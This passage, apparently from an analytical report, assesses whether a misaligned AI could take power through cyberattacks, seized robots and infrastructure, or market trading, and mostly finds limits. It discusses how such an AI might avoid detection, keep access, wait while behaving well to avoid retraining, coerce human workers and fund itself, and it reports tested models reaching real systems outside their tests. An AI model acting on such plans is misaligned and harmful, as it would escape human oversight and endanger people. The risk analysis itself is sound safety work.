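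It is hard to tell how much of the rise was due to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the regulator's total includes every kind of unauthorised access. Part of October's jump may also belong to earlier months, because companies can report a break-in some time after it happens. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total could be higher.

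The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes "largely automated" campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that a presidential order has the bureau write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term doesn't indicate how capable the systems are. The FBI did not say who was responsible. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) notes that the FBI gave no count of incidents and that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks.

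As far as anyone has reported, people started all of these attacks, for their own reasons. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. As evidence about takeover, the attacks show what the software can do when someone directs it at a target, but not that a model would choose to attack anyone.

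Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, while companies were testing their models' security skills, models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means. This shows that a model can get into systems it should not access without a criminal directing it. But the models were being tested on security at the time, and going beyond the limits of a test is very different from seeking power.

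A misaligned AI that wanted lasting power would also need to keep its access to the systems it broke into, perhaps in many places and for months. Most criminals don't need to do this, because a thief can copy a customer database in an afternoon, and it may not matter much if the company notices the next day. Counts of data breaches are therefore weak evidence of how often intruders keep their access for long.

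### What slows an intruder down

No two organisations have quite the same systems, which makes it harder to break into many of them. A flaw in one product gives access only to the machines that run it, and an intruder who has learned one company's network must start again at the next. This severely limits human attackers, because skilled people are scarce, but for an AI it may be mostly a matter of cost. If every network cost as little as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, breaking into ten thousand of them would cost about $1.7 million. Real, guarded networks would surely cost more, but the cost would have to be far higher before variety alone stopped a well-funded AI.

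Detection is probably a stronger limit. The NCSC found that the automated attacks of autumn 2026 were noisy and so easy to detect, though it warned that future tools might be built for stealth. Much of the AI's advantage comes from trying many things quickly, which also makes it conspicuous. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would have to try fewer things and wait longer, so the one-week worldwide takeover that RAND scripted looks harder to achieve quietly. An AI that did not care about being noticed could go faster, but it would have to win before people responded.

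The AI's own mistakes make detection more likely. On an undefended test range, a model that follows a false lead loses a few minutes before trying something else, but on a monitored network, every failed password gives a defender a chance to notice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, so it recovers from its errors well enough to finish the job, but this result doesn't measure how many errors it makes along the way. AISI planned to add active defences to its ranges, which would be a much better test of how likely those errors are to get a model caught.

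Some networks have no connection to the internet, so an AI can't reach them from outside without help from a person or from equipment that somebody carries in. Disconnection is not a perfect defence, since Stuxnet got into an Iranian plant that was cut off in this way. It also makes a system inconvenient to use and update.

Defenders can use the same models. Staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using them to look for mistakes in a copy of the institute's own research platform, and they found and fixed several real ones. The RUSI commentary argues that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will depend on what people can still add, such as niche skills, operations that involve physical machinery, and help from insiders. A rogue AI might have the skills but would be short of the other two. But if a company had already let a misaligned AI into its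 systems, to write code or answer email, the AI would be an insider itself and might not need to break in.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses very little if its software crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital may harm a patient if its defensive software mistakes a doctor for an intruder and locks the doctor out. Chismon did not think that ideas for autonomous defence were mature enough to rely on, and he expected attackers to benefit more from AI in the short term.

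### Whether attack or defence gains more

The balance between attack and defence in the short term may not be a good guide to the long term. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how this balance changes when both sides invest more. They describe a conflict with a contest success function, a formula that calculates the attacker's chance of winning from each side's investment. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws, more investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

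A toy example, which is not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find each flaw with probability *p*, which rises with investment. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed. For a single flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender does not is *p*(1 − *p*), so the attacker's chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

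The attacker does best at intermediate values of *p*. If *p* is very small, the attacker rarely finds anything, and if it is close to 1, the defender also finds nearly everything, leaving little to exploit.

The example assumes that every user installs every patch. The last column below shows what happens if a machine receives only four out of five patches.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker succeeds if users install every patch | Attacker succeeds if users install four in five |
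|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

If users fail to install one patch in five, the defender loses nearly all of the advantage it would have at high levels of investment. If they installed fewer than half of the patches, further investment by both sides would never favour the defender. Even if a program's maker finds every flaw, customers who do not install the patches remain exposed.

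The summary of *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that this kind of reasoning may help with AI that in effect scales up existing capabilities. Finding flaws in software is a good example, and there was a lot of evidence about it in 2026. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that by the autumn, large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

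Attackers and developers are both finding far more flaws than they used to, as the argument requires, but this does not mean that defence is about to win. If developers had nearly run out of flaws to find, they would be finding fewer each month, and in autumn 2026 they were still finding more. That suggests the world was in the lower or middle part of the table, where extra effort on both sides either helps the attacker or makes little difference. The number of flaws may also not be fixed, since programmers keep writing new code with new mistakes in it.

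The evidence on attacks fits the last column better than the middle one. The NCSC had told organisations in the spring to prepare for a "patch wave" of urgent updates, according to the OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). Martin reported in late September, and again at the start of November, that nobody had yet seen attacks rise to match the number of patches. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise and dated it from September. The attackers had mostly used known weaknesses that organisations had left open, rather than the newly discovered flaws that experts had worried about. For now, the bottleneck for defence seems to be getting organisations to fix the weaknesses they could already know about.

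How well this argument applies to a misaligned AI depends on how capable it is compared with the defenders' AI. If the two are about equally capable, the argument applies fairly well and may even understate the defenders' chances. In the toy example, the two sides search independently, but two copies of the same model would probably find many of the same flaws. Software makers given a new model first could fix many of the flaws that a rogue copy would later look for. The danger is that they would be trusting a model of the same kind to find the flaws and report them honestly.

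The argument assumes that both sides improve together, so it does not help defenders if the misaligned AI is far more capable than anything they have. Such a gap can open quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into the Zero Energy network, but its successors got in every time. After those results, the NCSC (2026) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* in December.

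Even if defenders keep up with attackers, they will not secure every system at once. A web browser usually updates itself within days, but the computer that controls a pump at a waterworks may run the same software for twenty years because engineers would have to stop the pump to update it.

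## From computers to vehicles, robots and infrastructure

An intruder in the computer that runs a waterworks pump could probably switch the pump off and might be able to damage it. Neither would give the intruder much power, because a stopped or broken pump does no useful work. To act on the physical world, an AI would have to get machines to work for it and keep them working for it after their owners noticed.

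### Stopping, breaking and using a machine

Accounts of hacked infrastructure tend not to distinguish between disruption, damage and useful control. An intruder *disrupts* a machine by stopping it from working for a while, *damages* it by leaving it in need of repair, and has *useful control* of it when it does work that serves the intruder's ends. For example, letting down a car's tyres disrupts it, wrecking its engine damages it, and driving it away is useful control.

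80,000 Hours describes Stuxnet as the first malware to cause physical damage. It ruined centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium, but the attackers gained no enriched uranium from it, and Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued enriching.

The attacks on Ukraine's power grid disrupted it but didn't give the attackers lasting control. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours, until engineers went to the substations and worked the switches by hand. A year later, in an attack that 80,000 Hours attributes to Russia, part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour. In a sense the attackers did control the grid, since they could operate its equipment, but they used that control only to cut power. To run the grid for their own benefit, they would have had to stop the engineers from taking it back the same day.

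The attackers in these few cases all wanted to do harm, so we don't know how far they would have got if they had tried to put the equipment to work. That would probably have been much harder, because most ways of interfering with a complicated machine make it stop, and very few make it do something new. An intruder might be able to halt a car factory by disrupting one stage of the line, but making the factory produce robots would require new tools at hundreds of stages, different parts from different suppliers, and months in which nobody cut the power.

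Intruders often use other people's computers, for example to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. But a computer is unusually easy to repurpose because the intruder only has to change its software, whereas a bottling plant's equipment is built for bottling, whatever software it runs.

Control can also be useful without being lasting or complete. A hijacked taxi might be of some use for the ten minutes before the operator noticed, whereas a factory would be worth taking only if the AI could keep it. An intruder that can only disrupt a system may still gain something by threatening to do so. Hospitals have paid criminals to unlock their files, and an AI that could black out a city could make demands in return for not doing it. But the AI would have to reveal itself to make the threat, and each blackout would help engineers trace the intrusion.

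RAND's Robot Insurgency goes from crashed vehicles and failing water systems to captured factories in a week. No known attack has made that jump.

### How much there is to seize

Factories were using 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is more than twice as many as seven years earlier. The typical industrial robot is an arm fixed to the floor that repeats a job such as welding car doors. It needs parts to arrive in exactly the right place and can't fetch them if they stop coming. Several hundred million people work in manufacturing, so there are still dozens of workers for every robot.

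China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 per cent of the world total, while the United States came second with almost 38,500. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of China's robots went to three industries: electronics (96,400), cars (78,900), and metal and machinery (78,700). An AI that got into these factories would have some useful equipment, but equipment for assembling phones is far from enough to make the chips inside them.

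Robots that work outside factories can usually move around, but most do only one job. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints a press release from the same federation. Nearly half carry goods, mainly around warehouses and on deliveries. The next largest groups guide visitors and clean floors.

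Driverless cars can do a whole job on public roads without anyone inside. Waymo, the leading American operator, had about 4,000 of them in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). State data show 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But the United States has more than 250 million other cars and trucks, nearly all of which need a driver. As its fleet grows, Waymo will also need more teleoperators, who assist the cars from a distance (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

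Drones are far more numerous, and several takeover stories give the AI a fleet of them. Ukraine's government said the country made more than two million in 2024. Many of these are cheap weapons that last for a single flight, so production figures are a poor guide to how many exist at any moment. An ordinary small drone flies for perhaps half an hour before somebody has to recharge it, and it is much better at observing objects than handling them.

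Humanoid robots matter out of proportion to their numbers because a machine with legs and hands could in principle use the stairs, tools and vehicles that people use. An AI with enough capable humanoids would not need specially automated plants. Nobody is sure how many there are. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100 worldwide, more than 22,000 worldwide, and more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) quotes the head of an industry body who put China's shipments at more than 40,000. The groups doing the counting probably define humanoids differently. The federation reported about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, counting only those taller than 140 centimetres.

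The count of 22,000 comes from Counterpoint, a market research firm that also looked at what the robots were for. More than 60 per cent went into entertainment, research, education and the collection of training data, according to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). Another 19 per cent guided visitors or served in shops. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and logistics 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots, which is roughly the number of cars Waymo has. Shipments passed 38,000 by the end of September, and DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to shops, theme parks and public places.

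The federation also says that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a human to control the robot remotely. This is a weakness of the software more than of the body, since the same robot does more when a person steers it. A more capable AI might therefore get more work out of existing robots, although it could not give them stronger motors or better fingers.

These figures will go out of date quickly. Counterpoint's total for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier. If shipments kept quadrupling every year, makers would ship about 1.4 million humanoids in the first half of 2029. Because demand from theme parks is limited, that would require far more buyers with real work for the robots than there are now.

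### Plants that run without people

As Carlsmith says, an AI would find it much harder to control industrial facilities that still need human workers. Workers do physical tasks that the AI has no body to do, and they can refuse. An AI in a shipyard's computers could change the schedules and orders, but the welders would still have to carry them out. They might do so for a while if nothing looked odd, but someone would call the manager once the orders stopped making sense.

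A plant without welders has nobody to ask that question, so 80,000 Hours expects hacking to become a more powerful technique as people automate more crucial infrastructure. But a plant that runs without people for a night can still depend on hundreds of them over a year, which makes it easy to overestimate how far automation has gone. The Japanese company Fanuc has long had robots that build other robots, with nobody on the factory floor for weeks at a time, but people still make and deliver many of the parts, repair the machines and keep the electricity on. Automation tends to replace the operators first, and the repair crews and suppliers much later, if at all.

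An AI might also be given control of automated machinery without having to seize it. If AI could run factories more cheaply than people, the owners would put it in charge, and they would buy the best robots available without much caring what had designed them. This could all happen openly. People could object at every stage, but somebody would also profit from each one. Carlsmith thinks the human position would be tenuous if AI systems drove most economic growth and the most capable of them were seeking power in unintended ways, however this came about.

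### Whether an AI could do without people

Until robots do most of the world's work, an AI would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working.

1. An AI can act only while it has working chips and the electricity to run them.
2. Chips, power stations and the equipment around them break or wear out, and somebody has to repair or replace them.
3. At present people do nearly all of this work, and machines could not do it without them.
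4. Therefore an AI that disabled humanity today would soon stop running.

An AI with no people to maintain its equipment might not stop running soon, because equipment wears out at very different speeds. A power grid needs fuel and repair crews, and much of it could fail within days or weeks if nobody came to work. Chips last for years. If one in twenty failed each year and nobody replaced any, about 60 per cent would still work after ten years. How long the AI lasted would therefore depend mostly on its electricity supply and how much power it needed. A data centre that draws as much power as a city would shut down when the grid failed, but a few servers might keep running on solar panels and batteries.

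The robot figures support the claim that machines could not take over the work. Tens of thousands of humanoids have been built so far, and many of them need a person to steer them. When a tree brings down a power line, a crew drives out, clears the tree and joins the cable. A driverless car could do only the driving. Chipmaking would be even harder to automate. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on a great many specialised suppliers.

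People who think an AI could get by anyway often suggest that it could use the equipment that was left. Rooftop solar panels should last 25 or 30 years, and the world contains enormous numbers of chips, motors, batteries and spare parts. This is a fair answer to the claim that the AI would stop at once. But robots would have to fetch the parts, and they would be wearing out too. Scavenging would therefore give the AI only a limited time to start manufacturing.

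Another suggestion is that an AI could start with a few robots that build more robots, which then build more. Whether this works depends on *R*, the number of working copies each robot can build before it breaks down. An AI that starts with *N* robots has *N* × *R*ᵏ after *k* generations. If it starts with 1,000, after ten generations it has about 6,200 if *R* is 1.2, but only 107 if *R* is 0.8. The number of robots grows only if *R* is above 1, and nobody has measured *R* because no robot can build another from scrap.

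There are reasons to expect *R* to be low. A robot made from salvaged car parts would probably be clumsier than the one that built it, so *R* would fall from one generation to the next, and a population that grew at first could still die out. Building would also wear down the original robots. Starting with more robots would make a single accident matter less, but it would not change *R*.

Even a high value would not be enough if the robots could not make every part they needed. If each new robot used chips from a salvaged stock, growth would end when the stock ran out, however good the robots were at metalwork. How soon that happened would depend partly on how many chips it takes to control one robot, which is disputed. Today's humanoid robots carry some of their own computing hardware, so simple movement cannot need much, but planning a whole industry could need much more.

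Defenders of the small start reply that modern supply chains are complicated because companies want to make products as cheaply as possible at an enormous scale. An AI with no competitors could put up with slow, expensive methods that no company would choose, and might get by with a much simpler industry. That is a good point, and it means we can't work out the minimum industry an AI would need from the supply chains we have. But simpler chip-making would still need very pure materials, precise instruments and a lot of trial and error. It would also produce worse chips, leaving the AI with less computing power when it had the most problems to solve.

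A better reply is that the AI could keep people working, by paying or forcing them, instead of replacing them. Most people do their jobs without asking who benefits. A police officer, for example, will arrest someone because a database shows a warrant. Forced labour also has a long history, though mostly in work like digging and picking crops, where an overseer can see whether anyone is slacking. It is harder to tell whether a technician in a chip plant is quietly doing the job badly. An AI that monitored every measurement might notice more than a human overseer would, but it would first need to know what good work looked like.

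This reply seems right that a takeover would not require robots, but it also concedes most of the original argument. An AI that depended on human workers would have to leave people with enough food, electricity and order to keep working, and it could not carry out its worst threats without harming itself. It would have to rely on money and persuasion, and the workers could still strike or sabotage the equipment for as long as it needed them.

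The argument also applies only to the present. An AI that understood it could behave well and wait while people built the robots it would need. Waiting is risky, because developers might discover its goals, retrain it or build a rival in the meantime. But people are spending billions to develop these robots, so the current lack of them is a poor long-term safeguard.

The dependence also does not restrain every AI. It gives a reason for caution to a system that needs to survive for a long time and can tell what it depends on. A system with a goal that it could finish in a week might not care, and one with bad judgement might underestimate the risk. Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, starts a nuclear war that would wreck the factories it needs. A real system that made the same mistake would not stay in power for long, but it would still harm the people caught up in the war.

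### What sets the pace

Machinery varies even more than computer networks do, since two waterworks may have pumps from different makers and different decades. An AI can deal with unfamiliar software partly by trying things on a copy until something works, but if it breaks a real pump while experimenting, the pump stays broken and an engineer comes to look at it. More automation would probably make machinery easier to attack, because buyers tend to settle on a few popular models. Two companies, AgiBot and Unitree, already ship about three-quarters of the world's humanoid robots, according to ChinaTechNews. One flaw might then expose a whole fleet, although the company running the fleet could also stop all of it with one decision.

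Manual overrides such as emergency stops, hand valves and circuit breakers let a person control equipment without going through the software. Operators used them to end the Ukrainian blackouts within hours. But they work only if someone is there who knows how to use them and which machines to stop, and RAND's players had no list of those machines. Automation weakens this limit when a company lets go of the staff who could run the plant by hand, or buys equipment that has no hand controls. Manual control is still the limit on this route that people could most easily keep in place, since a company or regulator could decide to pay for both the staff and the hand controls.

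Each new robot adds to the maintenance work, so having more of them would reduce an AI's need for people to do that work only once robots could repair one another. The federation lists high maintenance costs among the reasons humanoids have not spread further. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, describes supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance as "entirely separate challenges" from building a prototype.

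That depends on dexterity, which the federation also considers inadequate for everyday use. This limit could ease faster than the others because much of the problem is software, which a maker can update on every robot of the same model. Makers are working on it with some urgency. 杨 reports that they use unstaffed shops as training grounds, and that AgiBot's robots already work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Robots that can sort phones on a conveyor belt are still far from being able to rewire a substation in the rain, partly because that requires hands and sensors that survive years of use.

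The speed of building factories will probably remain a limit for longer than any other. The federation forecasts that companies will install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7 per cent a year. METR's software tests, by contrast, show AI abilities doubling in months. The forecast assumes that buyers will keep ordering robots for ordinary commercial reasons, so it does not show how fast a determined AI with plenty of money could expand. Even with money, the AI would face delays, because a chip plant takes years to build and its equipment comes from suppliers who have other customers. Robot factories still have to be built by paid human workers, but robots that could build them would speed up construction, and each new factory would then help to build the next.

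## Making money: investment, trading and paid work

An AI with money could buy many of the things it could not easily seize. It could keep using a server for years if it paid the bill, and it could usually hire people who would refuse to work for an intruder. This is why the AI has an income in almost every takeover story, even those mainly about hacking or persuasion.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Some copies might have the skills of quantitative traders, who trade using mathematical models. They could spend their earnings on more hardware, run more copies and earn more, until their "virtual economy" was at least as big as the human one. Karnofsky admits it is hard to say how quickly they could make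 money from trading. This is a large gap in his argument, because traders can beat the market only at other traders' expense, and several hundred million copies would soon have too few other traders to profit from.

80,000 Hours names four ways an AI could get money: stealing it, investing, selling goods and services, and gaining influence over rich people or organisations. Investment gets the most attention, perhaps because it seems to need only a computer and intelligence.

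### Why prices are hard to beat

Suppose a share trades at $100 and the public facts suggest it is worth $110. Anyone who notices can profit by buying it, and their buying pushes the price up until there is little left to gain. Professional traders do this constantly, so the price of a widely traded share already reflects most of what they know. To beat the market, an AI would have to know something they don't, or work it out before they do.

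*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) shows how little time a trader has to profit from news. It tests a rule that buys a share for a day after a headline reports good results and bets against it after bad results. On 2026 data, the rule earned 0.32 per cent per trade at the day's closing price, but the headlines often came out after the close, when a trader could no longer get that price. When the rule waited for the headline and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.07 per cent per trade.

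An advantage can also disappear after working for a long time. Trend-following (buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling) had been profitable on average for at least two centuries. In *Is Trend Still Your Friend?*, Kurth, Eisler and colleagues (2026) found that the fast version stopped paying in about 2009. Its Sharpe ratio (the yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies) fell from 0.84 to 0.12. They think this happened because automated dealers learned to back away from predictable orders, not because too much money was chasing the trends.

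An AI could instead invest across the whole stock market. An investment of $100 in American shares at the start of 1988 would have grown to $1,910 by the end of 2018 (Whyte, 2020, *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches ... Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims*). That is about 10 per cent a year, which is a good return on long-term savings but a slow way to fund a takeover.

### What a large order costs

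Even a trader who is right about a price can use the knowledge only up to a point. At any moment, few shares are on offer at the best price. For the most actively traded shares in Tokyo, it is typically about one ten-thousandth of a day's trading, as Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) report in *The "double" square-root law*. A large buyer uses these up and has to pay more for the next ones. The change in price that a trader's own orders cause is called *market impact*, and it follows a simple rule:

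cost ≈ Y · σ · √(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the order and V is the amount traded in a normal day. σ is the daily volatility, or roughly how far the price moves on a typical day, and Y is a constant that *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) describes as of order 1. If Y is 1, volatility is 2 per cent and the order is 10 per cent of the day's trading, the cost is 2% × √0.1, or about 0.63 per cent of the order's value. On a $10 million order, that is about $63,000.

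Strictly, the formula gives how far the price has moved by the end of the order. The buyer pays an average of about two-thirds of that increase in extra cost per share, because the earlier shares are cheaper, but the full figure is a common rough estimate.

The evidence for the rule is unusually good for a finding about human behaviour. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, examined every account that traded liquid shares in Tokyo over nearly eight years. They fitted a power of Q/V to each of 2,299 sets of share data. The average power was 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected a small bias in the method, and the average Y was 0.84. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found the same power for Apple shares, with a Y of about 0.7, or half that after a correction.

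A cleverer trader can't do much to reduce price impact. It depends mainly on the total amount bought, and only slightly on how many pieces the trader splits the order into or how long it takes, provided the order isn't too large a share of the trading. Maitrier and colleagues also shuffled the records of who had sent each order and got the same rule. That suggests prices move mechanically when someone buys, regardless of who the buyer is or what they know.

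The total cost grows faster than the size of the order, because a larger order costs a higher percentage of a larger sum. Suppose an AI can predict that a share will rise by 1 per cent. Trading in the share totals $100 million a day, volatility is 2 per cent, Y is 1, and the AI pays the impact cost both when it buys and when it sells.

| Order | Gain before impact | Cost of impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
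| $100,000 | $1,000 | $130 | $870 |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| $2.8 million | $28,000 | $19,000 | $9,000 |
| $6.25 million | $62,500 | $62,500 | Nothing |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $126,000 | A loss of $26,000 |

The AI makes the most money with an order of about $2.8 million, however many billions it has. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) defines a strategy's *capacity* as how far it can grow before trading costs and the effect of its own trades on prices outweigh its advantage. The AI can add capacity by trading shares in more companies and countries, but the number of markets is limited and it needs a correct prediction in each.

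Better predictions raise profits more than proportionally. If *g* is the expected gain and *c* is twice Y · σ, the profit is Q(*g* − *c*√(Q/V)), which is highest when Q = V(2*g*/3*c*)². Doubling *g* therefore makes the best order four times as large and the profit eight times as large. An AI that was far better than any human fund at predicting prices would thus have a much higher limit on its profits. It is unclear how much better an AI could be, since share prices move largely because of events that nobody has heard about yet.

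### The fund that stayed small

The Medallion fund, run by the American investment firm Renaissance Technologies, is the best-known example of a strategy with limited capacity. It returned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year on that measure. CXO Advisory, a site that summarises investment research, gives the compound rate as 63.3 per cent, which turns $100 into $398.7 million in 31 years.

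Nobody made $398.7 million that way, because investors could not leave their profits in the fund. Medallion has been closed to outsiders since 1993. Between 2010 and 2018 it returned more than 29 per cent every year after fees, yet its size stayed at about $10 billion because it paid the profits out. Whyte quotes Campbell Harvey, a finance professor, as saying that funds with a good idea often become less profitable as they take in more money and put it into the same strategies.

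A limit like this soon matters more than the AI's starting capital. Suppose an AI's capital compounds at Medallion's rate until it reaches the limit, and the AI then withdraws its profits each year and holds them in cash.

| Starting money | Most the strategy can absorb | Wealth after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 billion | $81 billion |
| $100 million | $10 billion | $140 billion |
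| $1 million | $100 billion | $513 billion |

The AI ends up 1.7 times as rich if it starts with a hundred times as much money, and 6.3 times as rich if its strategy can absorb ten times as much.

Over short periods, the starting amount matters more. After five years, $1 million has grown to only about $12 million, far below the limit, and an AI that started with $100 million is still a hundred times richer. An AI in a hurry would therefore need a lot of money at the start, from a source other than trading.

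We should be cautious about using Medallion as a benchmark. Bradford Cornell, the finance professor who analysed its returns, could not find a convincing explanation for them, and neither he nor the others Whyte interviewed knew of a computer-driven fund that had done as well for as long. Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a book about Renaissance, attributes the returns partly to plentiful cheap borrowing, but lenders would want to know who was borrowing. Still, $6 billion a year would be a lot of money for an AI with no wages to pay. Limited capacity makes it implausible that an AI could trade its way to owning the world, but it could become very rich.

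### How AI traders have done

Since late 2025 several groups have given language models money to trade with. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, six models traded cryptocurrency contracts and could borrow to make bets of up to 20 times their money. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen gained 22 per cent, DeepSeek gained 5 per cent, and the four American models lost between 31 and 63 per cent. In four later contests with different rules, eight models traded tokens that tracked the prices of American technology shares. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money.

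HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a longer contest, mainly in currencies. The largest record, in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), covers 3,505 agents that used money from members of the public to trade memecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens that usually start as jokes.

| Test | Length | Stake | Result |
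|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season (2025) | 17 days | $10,000 per model | 2 of 6 models made money |
| Alpha Arena, share round (2025) | About two weeks | $10,000 per model per contest | 6 of 32 results were profitable |
| HKU Business School (2026) | Six weeks | $100,000 per model | From +9.9% to −15.1% |
| Memecoin agents (2026) | 21 days | Users' own deposits | 16% made money; the median agent lost half |

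The memecoin agents were unlikely to profit because they paid 2.3 per cent on every trade and the organisers regularly eliminated the weakest token. But the same laboratory's later agents, which mostly traded with simulated money and paid far lower fees, also lost. Over one week in August 2026, 15 per cent of them were in profit, compared with 53 per cent of a sample of human amateurs on the same exchange.

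None of these contests lasted long enough to distinguish skill from luck. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of S needs roughly (2/S)² years before its profits can be clearly distinguished from chance. For a ratio of 1, which is higher than most funds achieve, that is four years. To show skill in 17 days, a model would need a ratio of about 9.

The rankings are roughly what we would expect if luck decided most of them. Grok lost 45 per cent in Alpha Arena's first season, and a newer version was the best performer in the next. DeepSeek came second in the first season and last in Hong Kong. Qwen won the first season with only 43 trades, then made 1,418 trades in a single contest of the share round. Some of this variation may not be luck, since the versions and markets differed, but nobody can rerun a live contest to find out. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) adds that a model can trade very differently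 from one run to the next, even on settings that should make it repeat the same trades.

Testing models on past prices allows more runs, but the models may remember what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved during 2022, and its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25.

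Wang's benchmark is designed to address both problems. It replays about a year of trading in each of three very different markets, hides names and dates in many of the runs, and shows each headline only after its publication time. In 91 runs of six models, none made a statistically significant profit beyond what it would have earned from general market movements. The models' trades did about as well as picking a random share from the same industry. In the 2020 crash, they cut their holdings of shares from 69 per cent of their money at the market's peak to 14 per cent at the bottom, and had raised them to only 42 per cent after most of the recovery. A simple trend-following rule made more than any of the models in 2020 and 2026. Even in this benchmark, two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

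These results are fairly strong evidence that giving a general-purpose model an account and some news isn't enough for it to beat the market. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models which explain finance well do not necessarily trade well. But Wang's models were small or mid-sized, and a misaligned AI would be unlikely to trade by reading headlines once a week. Current models are much better at writing software than at judging shares, so it would more likely do what quantitative firms do and write specialised software to search for small, repeated patterns.

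ThinkAdvisor quotes Jim Moran, a blogger who tracks eleven such contests, as saying that the same agents should do better inside a leading hedge fund, which has private research and better ways to place orders. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at a hedge fund, points out that anyone whose AI trader worked would keep quiet about it. The public record is therefore biased towards failure by an unknown amount.

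### When everyone has the same idea

Karnofsky's argument relies on large numbers of AIs, but a thousand copies of a trader do not make a thousand times the profit of one. If they all spot the same underpriced share, their combined orders push up the price they pay. In Barton and colleagues' memecoin experiment, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour, and the agents' portfolios grew more alike as the experiment went on.

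Even fairly small sums can be too large for an obscure investment. *One Basket, Many Experts* (2026) compared investments chosen by a machine-learning method with a list chosen by experts. After trading costs, the method beat the experts' list with a portfolio of €100,000 but did slightly worse with €300,000, because some of its choices were thinly traded. It would lose its advantage at an even smaller sum if many users followed its choices.

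A well-coordinated AI could stop its copies from bidding against one another, but it would still have to compete with trading firms. These firms can rent or build models of similar ability, and they already have data, fast connections and plenty of capital. If a new model can find a pattern in prices, several firms using that model will probably find it too, and the profit will shrink as they trade on it. A misaligned AI would therefore profit from its ability mainly while others lacked it, like the AI in the 1920 story that did sums over the telephone.

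### Earning by work

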